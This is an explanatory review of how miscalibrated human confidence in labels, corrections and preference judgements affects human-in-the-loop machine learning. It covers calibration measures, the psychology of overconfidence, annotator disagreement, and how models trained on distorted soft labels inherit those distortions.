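# Miscalibrated human confidence as a source of error in human-in-the-loop machine learning

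## What calibrated confidence is and where it enters a learning system

A human-in-the-loop system is a machine learning system that takes labels, corrections, decisions or preferences from people during training or use. Organisations build them when they do not trust a model to work alone, or when only people can supply the answers it should learn. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) describe a typical one, an accounting platform from their own company. A model proposes a category for each transaction, a bookkeeper confirms or corrects it, and the corrections go back into the training data. Over six months, 483 bookkeepers made 541,621 such reviews and left the model's answer unchanged in 71% of them.

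Many designs treat the person's answer as final. In active learning, where an algorithm selects the examples most worth labelling and a person labels them, researchers call that person the "oracle". *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) points out that theoretical work treats the oracle as merely a way to obtain true labels. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes the same assumption in systems where an expert corrects a model's intermediate findings, namely that the expert is always certain and always right. Real annotators are sometimes nearly sure and sometimes guessing, and they can usually report which. Their stated confidence is the probability they attach to their own answer, expressed as a number, a word or a point on a scale. It often doesn't match their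 accuracy, and a system can go wrong either by taking it at face value or by ignoring it.

Training labels are usually hard labels, which name one class and discard the annotator's confidence. A soft label can keep that confidence by giving each class a probability. de Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, use a hospital dataset of 906 urine cultures in which medical experts judged each case as infection or no infection and rated their confidence from 5 to 10. A verdict of "infection" with confidence 7 becomes a soft label of 0.7 for infection and 0.3 for no infection, whereas the hard label is just "infection".

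The learner then treats the hard label as a claim of 100% confidence, however confident the expert was. For example, a common training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the labelled class, and it reaches zero only when that probability is 1. If the model gives 0.7, the expert's own figure, the loss is still about 0.36, so training pushes the probability higher.

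Enough hard labels can recover some of the information lost by not recording confidence. De Vries and Thierens note that three hard labels for one class and one for the other, all at the same point in the data, carry roughly the same information as a single soft label of 0.75 and 0.25. This works if the hard labels follow the true outcomes. But four experts who each think infection is 75% likely will all write "infection", so their labels won't reflect their uncertainty.

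### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the definition that psychologists still use. A person is calibrated if, over the long run, the share of true statements among those they assign a given probability equals that probability. Someone whose 80% statements come true 70% of the time is overconfident, and someone whose 80% statements come true 95% of the time is underconfident. Because the definition applies to groups of statements, one false statement made at 70% does not show that a person is miscalibrated, but 10,000 independent statements at 70%, of which only 25 are true, are strong evidence of it.

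In a hypothetical example, three annotators answer the same twenty questions with two options each, and state a confidence between 0.5 and 1 for every answer. Each annotator gets fourteen right.

| Annotator | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| A | 0.80 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.40 |
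| A | 1.00 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.70 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 4.20 |
| C | 0.90 | 6 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 4.86 |
| C | 0.95 | 14 | 14 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

To draw a calibration curve, one sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and plots the share right in each group against the mean stated confidence. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal. Annotator A's curve has one point on it, at 0.60, and two points below it. (Machine learning researchers call the same plot a reliability diagram.)

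The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the curve as the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the answers.

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_k - \text{mean confidence}_k\bigr|$$

For A this is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.15. For B it is 0, and for C about 0.31. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) gives the formula with ten groups, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applies it to neural networks. Lichtenstein and colleagues list the same sum as a "mean absolute discrepancy score" from 1961.

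The ECE formula takes absolute values, so it cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Telling them apart requires the curve, or at least the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy, which is 0.85 − 0.70 = +0.15 for A.

ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that using wider groups can only lower the measured error, because gaps of opposite sign cancel within a group. If one group ran from 0.90 to 1.00 and included all of C's answers, C's ECE would fall from 0.31 to 0.24. Narrow groups can contain too few answers, which is a bigger problem with people than with models because people label far fewer items. If an annotator's 200 answers are spread evenly over ten groups, each group has twenty, and an estimate of a true accuracy of 80% from twenty answers has a standard error of about nine percentage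 points. An ECE computed for a single annotator may therefore be unreliable.

The Brier score needs no grouping. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, define it as the mean of (f − d)², where f is the stated probability and d is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For confidence in one's own answers, d is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A's squared errors add up to 4.60, and dividing by twenty gives a score of 0.23. B scores 0.21 and C about 0.24.

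Lichtenstein and colleagues set out a way of splitting this score, due to Murphy, that explains the ranking:

$$\text{Brier} = \bar{c}(1-\bar{c}) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (r_k - c_k)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (c_k - \bar{c})^2$$

Here $r_k$ is the stated confidence in a group, $c_k$ is the fraction of answers in that group that are correct, and $\bar{c}$ is the fraction correct overall. The first term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three annotators because they are equally accurate. The second term measures miscalibration, and the third measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level. A's score is 0.21 + 0.03 − 0.01, and B's is 0.21 + 0 − 0.

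So B is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because B's confidence doesn't show which six answers are wrong. Stone and Opel use the example of a doctor who always puts the chance that a newborn will be a boy at 50%, which is right on average but doesn't help predict any particular birth. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) classes this as the weakest grade of calibration, where a predictor gives the overall rate for every case. At the other end of its scale is a predictor that gives each case its true probability.

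C is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly (0.21 + 0.245 − 0.21). A supervisor who knew C's habits could accept every answer given at 0.95 and recheck only the six given at 0.90, which would catch all six mistakes. With A, rechecking the ten answers below full confidence would catch four of the six. B's confidence gives the supervisor no way to choose which answers to recheck, even though B has the best Brier score of the three.

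One measure of discrimination, used among others in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, subtracts a person's mean confidence when wrong from their mean confidence when right. On this measure A (0.07) scores higher than C (0.05), even though C gave every right answer more confidence than every wrong one, because C uses only a narrow range of the scale. A better choice here is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.62 for A, 0.50 for B and 1.00 for C. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe this quantity as the area under a curve and explain that, unlike simple correlations, it does not change with a person's general readiness to report high confidence. It does tend to rise when the task gets easier, so comparing annotators who worked on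 different material is risky.

Fleming and Lau also complain that researchers often conflate the two properties, and inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Sinha and Pandey, for instance, use "metacognitive calibration" to mean a reviewer's tendency to correct the model when and only when it is wrong, which is much closer to what this report calls discrimination. The difference matters in practice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recalibrated both human and model confidence before using them to choose whose answer to take. They still gained almost nothing over the model alone, partly because the model's confidence was much the same on its right and wrong answers.

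### Four shapes of miscalibration

Two people with the same ECE can be wrong in quite different ways. de Vries and Thierens, who wanted to simulate badly calibrated annotators, took four patterns from the psychology literature and wrote them as one formula, where p is the true probability of an outcome:

$$\text{stated} = p + \frac{b}{e}\,\sin(e\pi p)$$

The size of b sets the strength of the distortion, and its sign sets the direction. When e = 1, a positive b makes probabilities too high across the whole scale (overprediction), and a negative b makes them too low (underprediction). When e = 2, the distortion changes sign at one half, so a negative b pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1 (overextremity), and a positive b pulls them towards the middle (underextremity).

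Take a strength of 0.3 and a true probability of 0.75. For e = 1 the sine is 0.71, so the stated value moves by 0.21, up to 0.96 or down to 0.54. For e = 2 the sine is −1 and the shift is 0.15, which gives 0.90 when b is negative and 0.60 when it is positive. The same calculation at other points on the scale fills out the picture:

| Shape | e | b | Stated when p = 0.25 | Stated when p = 0.50 | Stated when p = 0.75 |
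|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overprediction | 1 | +0.3 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Underprediction | 1 | −0.3 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Overextremity | 2 | −0.3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Underextremity | 2 | +0.3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

At a stated probability of 0.75, overprediction and overextremity both make the estimate too high, and people commonly call both overconfidence. At 0.25, overprediction still makes the estimate too high, but overextremity makes it too low. The two are therefore hard to tell apart from the upper half of the scale alone. The difference matters to a learner because an annotator who overpredicts a disease overstates its probability across the whole scale, while an overextreme annotator understates it in unlikely cases.

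The shapes also differ in their effect when someone rounds a soft label to a hard one. In a two-class problem, overextremity and underextremity at this strength never move a probability across one half, so the hard label is the same as a calibrated report would give. Underprediction can flip the label, for example by turning a true 0.60 into a stated 0.31.

The formula is more regular than human confidence. As long as the absolute value of b stays below about 0.32, all four curves rise steadily, so the distortion preserves the order of the cases, and anyone who knew the curve could undo it exactly. The distortion also leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and never turns an uncertain case into a claim of certainty, whereas annotator A did so ten times. De Vries and Thierens make their simulated annotators less regular by scaling the distortion with a random factor that averages 1.

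### Error, doubt and miscalibration

A wrong answer doesn't necessarily indicate miscalibrated confidence. Two of A's five answers at 0.60 were wrong, which is the error rate expected at that confidence. An annotator can also be miscalibrated without making any errors. One who gets every item right but reports 0.60 each time is badly underconfident.

An honest report of doubt is often the most accurate answer an annotator can give. Collins and colleagues give the example of a bird whose tail is not visible in the photograph. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, list other sources of doubt, including noisy images, instructions that annotators read differently, and items that belong to more than one class. They had 480 people relabel images of digits, some from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits,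 by answering yes, no or unsure for each possible digit. In the MNIST sample, the new majority label differed from the original for only about 3% of images, but annotators were not unanimous on about 40%. If a changed majority is a fair sign that the original label was wrong, doubt was more than ten times as common as error, even on a task that most people would call easy.

Annotators are miscalibrated when their stated confidence does not match their accuracy, as when someone is right only 70% of the time on answers they call "90% sure". Better instructions may correct errors and a sharper photograph may remove doubt, but neither will necessarily correct miscalibration. A single answer is seldom enough to identify which of these problems is present. An annotator who reports 0.5 confidence on a blurred digit might be well calibrated or underconfident, and only their record on similar items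 can show which.

A record of past judgements cannot always show whether someone's confidence was calibrated, because some questions have no single right answer to score against. If an image lies halfway between a 4 and a 9, the best soft label divides the probability between them. Pavlovic and colleagues consider the expected calibration error unsuited to such tasks because it checks only the most likely class. They instead compare the model's whole distribution with the distribution of human judgements. This is a useful measure of agreement with people, but it cannot show whether those people were well calibrated.

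### Where the mismatch enters

Human confidence enters a learning system at four points. The first is training labels, where an annotator's stated or assumed confidence sets the probability that the model is trained to reproduce. The second is corrections at prediction time. In a concept intervention, for example, a radiologist replaces a model's "no fracture" with "fracture" and the system recalculates its diagnosis. If the replacement is entered as certain, it carries full weight even if the radiologist was only fairly sure. The third is joint decisions, where a person takes advice from a model, or a rule merges their two answers or picks one of them. Misplaced confidence can then give the weaker judgement too much weight. The fourth is preference judgements, where people compare a model's outputs and a reward model learns to score outputs from their choices. Raters who like an assured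 tone may end up training a language model to sound surer than it should. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility but does not test it.

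## How people's confidence departs from their accuracy

Most of what psychologists know about confidence comes from general-knowledge quizzes. In the standard design, a person reads a question with two possible answers (is absinthe a precious stone or a liqueur?), picks one, and states the probability that it is right. A guess is right half the time, so the scale runs from 0.5 to 1. In a "full-range" design, the person instead gives a probability between 0 and 1 that a statement is true, which is closer to writing a soft label.

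Studies usually find that people are overconfident. In typical figures from Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people are right about 60% of the time when they state a confidence of 0.70 and about 75% of the time when they state 0.90, and they are wrong on about 20% of the answers they call certain. People believed these claims of certainty enough to risk money on them. Lichtenstein and colleagues found similar calibration curves for American armed forces personnel, employees of a research institute and British undergraduates.

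Their review also contains exceptions. In one study, 150 Israeli students estimated the chances of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, such as a meeting with Mao. Their 1,921 estimates were almost perfectly calibrated over most of the scale. The students had no training and no expertise in foreign affairs, and the reviewers couldn't explain the result. In another study, twenty students took a four-option classroom test. They usually put all their probability on a single answer, and those answers were right 98.7% of the time. A system that reduced every claim of certainty by the standard 20% would have made these students' labels worse.

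### Hard and easy questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. With two-option questions, the switch happens when people get about 75% right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared sixteen of their own experiments, in which the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92% but mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two were strongly correlated (0.91), so people noticed that some quizzes were harder but didn't adjust their confidence enough.

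On nearly impossible tasks, people's confidence did not predict their accuracy. People who guessed whether European or Asian children had drawn a sketch, or whether a stock would be up or down in three weeks, were right about half the time no matter how sure they were.

In a 1962 study by Oskamp, one of the older ones in the review, undergraduates, clinical trainees and experienced clinical psychologists did what was essentially an annotation task. They read 200 personality-test profiles of hospital patients, labelled each patient as psychiatric or medical, and gave their confidence. All three groups were overconfident overall. The undergraduates were the most overconfident, with 70% of their labels right at a mean confidence of 78%. On the easy profiles, all three groups were underconfident, with 87% right at a mean confidence of 83%. Applying a single correction to all of a person's labels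 would therefore make some of them worse, because the same person can be overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Don Moore and Paul Healy separated three things that researchers had been calling overconfidence. Overestimation means thinking you did better than you did. Overplacement means ranking yourself too high compared with other people. Overprecision means being too sure that what you believe is correct, for example by giving too narrow a range for an estimate.

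People's estimates of their own scores and of how they rank against others can err in opposite directions. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* describes a 2007 finding by Moore and Small that on easy tasks people underestimate their own scores but rank themselves too high relative to others, and that they do the reverse on hard tasks. Suppose everyone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone scores 2. Someone who has just taken it has some evidence about their own score and less about other people's, so they might guess 3 for themselves and 4 for the average. They have overestimated their score and still placed themselves below average. Asking crowd workers whether they are better than most is therefore a poor substitute for asking how likely their answers are to be right.

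Overprecision is the most striking of the three. To measure it, researchers ask people for a range that has only a 2% chance of missing the true value. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, the ranges typically missed 20% to 50% of the time. In one of these studies, 31 people predicted quantities such as the consumer price index with years of past data in front of them, and their ranges still missed 42% of the time. For eleven of the fourteen questions, they could have avoided every miss by using the lowest and highest past values as their range.

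How well people's confidence matches their accuracy depends heavily on how researchers ask about it. When one team asked small groups about the same quantities in different ways, the true value fell outside the range people considered likely 34% of the time for those who gave ranges, but only 5% of the time for those who gave probabilities for fixed values.

For a single two-option question, overestimation and overprecision are the same thing. An annotator who reports 90% confidence but is right 75% of the time both expects too high a score and is too sure of each answer.

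### How much of this is noise?

Some of these patterns would appear even if people's thinking were unbiased. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu argued in 1994 that random error in people's reports can look like overconfidence, and Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) extended the argument to the hard-easy effect in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*.

A hypothetical annotator always knows exactly how likely she is to be right. She labels 300 items, of which 100 are pure guesses, 100 give her a 75% chance of being right, and 100 are certain. She reports her confidence carelessly on a three-point scale. One report in five is a step too high and one in five is a step too low, except where the scale has no further step.

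| Items | Reported 0.50 | Reported 0.75 | Reported 1.00 | Mean report | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (true chance 0.50) | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Medium (true chance 0.75) | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Easy (true chance 1.00) | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| **Share right** | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 | | |

Grouping her 300 answers by difficulty, as in the rows, makes her look overconfident on hard items and underconfident on easy ones, which is the hard-easy effect. Grouping the same answers by the confidence she reported, as in the columns, makes her look overconfident when she says 1.00 and underconfident when she says 0.50. Both patterns appear even though her judgement is unbiased, and her mean confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.75.

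Luck adds to the effect. A group of crowd workers might all have a true accuracy of 75% and all state their confidence as 0.75. On a twenty-question qualification test, chance alone will often move a score by ten percentage points. Workers who score 65% will look overconfident and those who score 85% will look underconfident, although their true accuracy and stated confidence are the same. Juslin and colleagues call this problem "linear dependency". The accuracy score is used both to sort people and to calculate their overconfidence, so any error in it affects both steps. A simple precaution is to sort workers on one half of the test and measure their overconfidence on the other.

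How overconfident people appear also depends on how the questions are chosen. A quiz-writer who likes surprising facts will pick questions where a sensible rule of thumb gives the wrong answer, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Several researchers found that overconfidence shrank or vanished when they drew questions at random from a natural set. Critics replied that this happened because the random questions were easier.

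Juslin and colleagues reanalyzed the published data on two-option general-knowledge questions. When they controlled for the limits of the scale and for linear dependency, the hard-easy effect almost disappeared. The difference between selected and representative questions remained, and difficulty did not explain it. They concluded that these data give very little support to the idea that people process information overconfidently.

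That's a strong argument about causes, but I don't think it solves the problem for machine learning. As the table shows, a model receives only the reported confidence. If labels marked 1.00 are right 95% of the time, treating them as certain is a mistake whether the annotator was biased or careless. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Asking the annotator again and averaging the answers should remove much of the noise, but it would leave a steady bias unchanged.

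These artefacts also don't easily explain some of the evidence. In Oskamp's study, a statistical rule had sorted the profiles into easy and hard, so the judges' luck did not affect the sorting. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff built a hard test and an easy test from questions they had used before, gave them to two new groups of people, and found the usual pattern. The limits of the scale could still explain part of both results, but they can't easily explain ranges that miss 42% of the time, since people can always make a range wider.

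The finding about selected questions may matter for active learning, because the algorithm chooses which examples people label. An annotator who is well calibrated on ordinary cases could be overconfident on the cases the algorithm selects. This is an inference from quizzes and needs testing on real labelling queues.

### Who is well calibrated

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. The United States Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts from across the country between April 1967 and March 1968. For the period immediately after each forecast, the stated probability and the observed frequency differed by an average of only 0.03 across more than 16,800 forecasts. For the most distant period, the average difference was 0.05.

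Weather forecasters were once less well calibrated. In 1951, eight professionals in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain that were too high over most of the scale, a pattern called overprediction. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect the forecasters were hedging, because the public forgives a false forecast of rain more readily than unexpected rain. An annotator who fears missing a tumour more than raising a false alarm has a similar reason to overpredict.

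The usual explanation for the forecasters' success is feedback. They state a probability every day and find out the next day whether it rained. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives a theoretical reason why this should help. Someone who learns the outcome of every earlier event before judging the next should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, they should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent, which they often won't.

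An annotator labelling scans from a new machine might rely on one visual sign. She thinks the sign is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or only 50% of the time on this machine, so 70% confidence in each label is reasonable. But if she labels a thousand scans without feedback, she will turn out to have been right about 90% or about 50% of the time, and her confidence will have been miscalibrated either way. Feedback would have shown her early on which it was. Annotators who must choose one reading of ambiguous instructions and apply it to thousands of items are in much the same position.

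Expertise alone seems to do less to improve calibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students fifty questions on psychology and fifty on general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both, and their calibration was no better in their own field. A clinician who labels a profile may never learn whether the label was correct, so years of practice do not necessarily improve calibration.

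Feedback isn't a complete explanation either. One expert predicted attendance at 175 films or double features over more than a year and learned the result each time, yet improved only in the first few days. When 28 participants in another weather study forecast quantities such as total rainfall over five days, half of the true values fell in regions they had given a combined probability of only 28%. The forecasters' skill may depend as much on practice with a particular question as on feedback in general. Lichtenstein and colleagues did not determine whether the forecasters' good results came from training, experience, special instructions or the quantities they predicted.

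### Is calibration a stable trait?

If each person had a fixed bias, a project could measure it once and correct for it from then on. The evidence that bias is fixed is mixed. People differ widely in their calibration. In a 1961 listening experiment, four people judged 1,200 trials each, and only one came close to being well calibrated. In another, changing the background noise shifted two listeners' calibration but not the third's. Personality tests haven't helped much in predicting who will be well calibrated.

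Calibration also carries over imperfectly from one task to another. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to give better probabilities, and the improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of their subjects used probabilities well on some tasks before training. A bias measured on one kind of material may therefore be a poor guide to how the same person will behave on another.

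A short test can miss miscalibration, even on a single task. Lichtenstein and colleagues ran a preliminary simulation of someone who gives a probability of 0.2 when she should say 0.35, and 0.8 when she should say 0.7. On a test of 100 items, she could have up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated. Few annotation projects give each worker 100 questions with known answers.

### Annotators and crowd workers

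People who run crowdsourcing projects often worry that their weakest workers overrate themselves the most. The quiz data provide some support for this, because the least knowledgeable people were substantially overconfident on the hardest items. It's also plausible, because someone who doesn't know enough to answer a question may not know enough to see that their answer is wrong.

But the confidence scale guarantees part of this pattern. On a two-option task with a scale from 0.5 to 1, a worker who is right half the time cannot be underconfident, so any error in their confidence must be overconfidence. Sorting workers by a short test adds the luck effect described above. A study of self-assessment among low performers is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge unless it uses one set of questions to sort workers and another to measure their calibration.

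Xu and colleagues recently collected answers and confidence ratings on a wide range of tasks from more than 420 lay people, recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay participants. Each question received three to five answers. Individual raters were right 78% of the time on one deception-detection task and 9.5% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. To be calibrated on both, raters would have to lower their mean confidence from 78% to below 10%. In the older quizzes, people's confidence changed much less than their accuracy, so the same raw confidence rating is unlikely to indicate the same accuracy on such different tasks.

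Xu and colleagues fitted their recalibration map on 40% of the questions and applied the same map to individual raters. A shared map can remove only the distortions that the raters have in common. All the raters were lay people, so the results may not carry over to specialist annotators, such as those who label medical scans or bird species.

### When annotators legitimately disagree

When a question has no single right answer, researchers commonly score confidence against the majority label, which can make an honest annotator look miscalibrated.

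Suppose 70% of competent readers would call each of 100 comments rude. One annotator labels every comment "rude" with a confidence of 0.70, and a second does the same with a confidence of 1.00. If their labels are scored against the majority opinion, both are right every time, so the first appears underconfident by 30 points and the second appears perfectly calibrated. If their labels are scored against a reader picked at random, both are right 70% of the time, so the first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident by 30 points.

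Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, used classifiers to demonstrate the problem, and the arithmetic is the same for people. They used pairs of sentences where readers decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the dataset's creators had chosen pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed. They then built an "oracle" whose confidence in each answer was the exact share of people who chose it. The oracle always picked the majority answer, so its accuracy was 100%, but its average confidence was only about 75%. Its expected calibration error was therefore 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model.

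Another proposal, like that of Pavlovic and colleagues, is to compare a model's whole distribution with the human one, in this case item by item. The strictest measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. If people split 60/30/10 across three answers and a model assigns them 90/5/5, the distance is half of 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05, or 0.30. Of two looser measures, one compares overall uncertainty and the other compares the ranking of the answers.

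Temperature scaling, a common fix for miscalibration, divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities more or less extreme. How well it appears to work depends on the measure. It cut the ordinary model's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced the average distance from human opinion only from 0.26 to 0.22.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, calculate ECE against labels drawn at random according to how annotators voted, rather than against the majority label, and average the result over 100 draws. In an artificial dataset where one cluster of points had a 70/30 split, temperature scaling fitted to majority labels made the model more confident in the majority answer than the annotators were. It reduced the ordinary ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the error on their measure from 6.26% to 9.64%.

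The two proposals need different numbers of votes per item. Comparing distributions item by item requires many annotators. With only three votes per item and a true split of 70/30, even a perfect prediction would be about 0.21 away from the observed votes on average. Tao and colleagues' measure pools items, so it can work with fewer votes on each. When they fitted temperature scaling to one randomly drawn annotation per example, it performed as well as when they used the full distribution. A project with only one label per item may therefore still have a usable target, provided each label is one person's vote rather than the majority vote of several people.

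Both methods treat the spread of human opinion as the truth. That seems right for whether a comment is rude, but less so for another of Tao and colleagues' examples, a skin lesion that dermatologists might call benign or malignant. The lesion is one or the other, and a biopsy can often determine which. If 70% of dermatologists call each lesion in a set malignant, but only half of the lesions are, an annotator who gives each one a 0.70 probability of malignancy matches her colleagues and is still overconfident.

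## Training on labels with the wrong confidence

If dermatologists give every lesion a 0.70 probability of malignancy when only half are malignant, a model trained on their labels will also predict about 0.70. This happens because most classifiers are trained to minimise cross-entropy loss.

### Why a model copies the average label

Take one input and a question with two answers. Several annotators each give a soft label, and the average probability they give to "yes" is $\bar{q}$. If the model predicts "yes" with probability $m$, its average cross-entropy loss is

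$$L(m) = -\bar{q}\log m - (1-\bar{q})\log(1-m)$$

The individual labels have dropped out, and only their average remains. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = \frac{m-\bar{q}}{m(1-m)}$$

The slope is negative when $m$ is below $\bar{q}$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at $m = \bar{q}$. For the dermatologists' lesions, the loss is 0.61 if the model predicts 0.70 and 0.69 if it predicts the correct 0.50, so training pushes the model away from the right answer. The result is the same with more than two classes, because the loss is then a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the average label and the prediction. KL divergence measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they match.

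This loss does not include the true outcome. If half the annotators state 0.69 and half state 0.11 for a case whose true probability is 0.40, their errors cancel and the model learns 0.40. If the annotators share an error, it stays in the average no matter how many of them there are.

Testing the model on more labels from the same people won't reveal the problem either. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that when a test set has more positive labels than the model predicts, the model may be underpredicting or the annotators may be calling too many cases positive. Adding test examples generally doesn't remove the annotators' bias, and averaging or majority voting may not remove it either. A model that has learned its annotators' bias can therefore look better calibrated than one that predicts the true probabilities.

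The same rule applies to hard labels, whose average is the share of annotators who chose a class. If every annotator answers "no" with 60% confidence, the average for "yes" is 0, and training pushes the model towards certainty that the answer is "no". *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) describes this effect in classifiers trained on consensus labels. These classifiers put most of their probability on the majority label because the loss penalises any probability placed elsewhere.

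All this describes the best possible fit to the training data. Training may stop before the model reaches that fit. The training data also usually includes only a few labels for each input, so the model averages over inputs it treats as similar. If one annotator labelled every scan from one hospital, the model could learn that annotator's habits as though they were facts about the hospital's patients.

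### What each shape of miscalibration does

The table below uses the distortion formula from de Vries and Thierens, with a strength of 0.3 and a true probability of 0.40. The last column assumes the same annotators record only the answer they think is more likely.

| Annotators' confidence | Model learns from soft labels | Decision at a cut-off of 0.5 | Model learns from hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
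| Calibrated | 0.40 | No | 0 |
| Overprediction | 0.69 | Yes | 1 |
| Underprediction | 0.11 | No | 0 |
| Overextremity | 0.31 | No | 0 |
| Underextremity | 0.49 | No | 0 |

Overprediction changes the model's answer from "no", which would have been right 60% of the time, to "yes", which is right 40% of the time. At this strength, it does the same to every case with a true probability between about 0.27 and 0.50. Underprediction of the same strength changes "yes" to "no" in cases between 0.50 and about 0.73.

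Overextremity makes the model's probabilities wrong without changing the class it predicts. Whether that matters depends on how people use the model. A doctor who treats any patient with at least a one-in-three chance of infection would treat at 0.40 but not at 0.31.

The damage also depends on whether the model has the same information as the annotator. Suppose an expert has read each patient's notes but the model gets only laboratory values. Among patients with identical laboratory values, half have a true probability of 0.10 and half have 0.70, for an average of 0.40. An overextreme expert states about 0.01 for the first half and 0.84 for the second. These average 0.43, so the model's estimate is nearly right even though the expert was wrong about every patient. An overpredicting expert states 0.19 and 0.94, which average 0.57, and the decision still flips. Overextreme errors can partly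 cancel because they push low and high probabilities in opposite directions, whereas overprediction raises both.

### Simulated annotators on 17 datasets

De Vries and Thierens tested whether soft labels are still worth using when annotators are miscalibrated. Real datasets rarely include true probabilities, so they constructed them. For each of 17 public datasets, they trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and treated its predictions as the truth. They then hid some of the features, filled them in 1,000 times with plausible values and counted how often the forest predicted each class. They used these frequencies as the true soft labels. They made a low-uncertainty and a high-uncertainty version of each dataset, hiding more features in the high-uncertainty version.

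They distorted the labels with each of the four shapes, at strengths from 0 to 0.3, and ran 250 random splits with 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. The base classifiers were logistic regression, naive Bayes, decision trees and a support vector machine. From each one, they built methods that used the full soft label and methods that used only its most probable class, both as single classifiers and as ensembles that average many classifiers. One soft-label method copies each example once per class and weights each copy by that class's probability. For logistic regression, this gives the cross-entropy loss above.

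Without distortion, the best soft-label ensemble significantly outperformed the best hard-label methods for three of the four base classifiers, but the result for naive Bayes was inconclusive.

De Vries and Thierens then scored the methods as the distortion grew. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, and the total variation distance between the model's predictions and the clean soft labels.

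The soft-label ensembles got worse on both measures as underprediction or underextremity grew stronger. Stronger overprediction or overextremity also lowered their AUC, but on the low-uncertainty data it at first brought them closer to the clean labels. This may be because ensembles tend to make cautious predictions, which mildly exaggerated labels would offset. The support vector machine with copied and weighted examples improved steadily as overprediction or overextremity increased, although it started out performing poorly.

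The hard-label methods often gained AUC at low strengths, then levelled off or declined. De Vries and Thierens don't explain this. Perhaps the random part of their distortion sometimes flips the label of a near-even case, so the hard labels reflect some of the doubt that rounding had removed.

Despite these differences, the soft-label ensembles had the best AUC under all four shapes and the smallest distance on the high-uncertainty data. On the low-uncertainty data, the soft-label and hard-label ensembles had about the same distance, which makes sense because rounding changes little when the true probabilities are already close to 0 or 1.

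The AUC result is weaker evidence than it seems, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, which the four distortion curves preserve. A model that exactly copied a two-class annotator's distorted probabilities would lose no AUC, however badly calibrated it became. The distance measure can detect inherited miscalibration, but on that measure soft labels had an advantage only for the more uncertain data.

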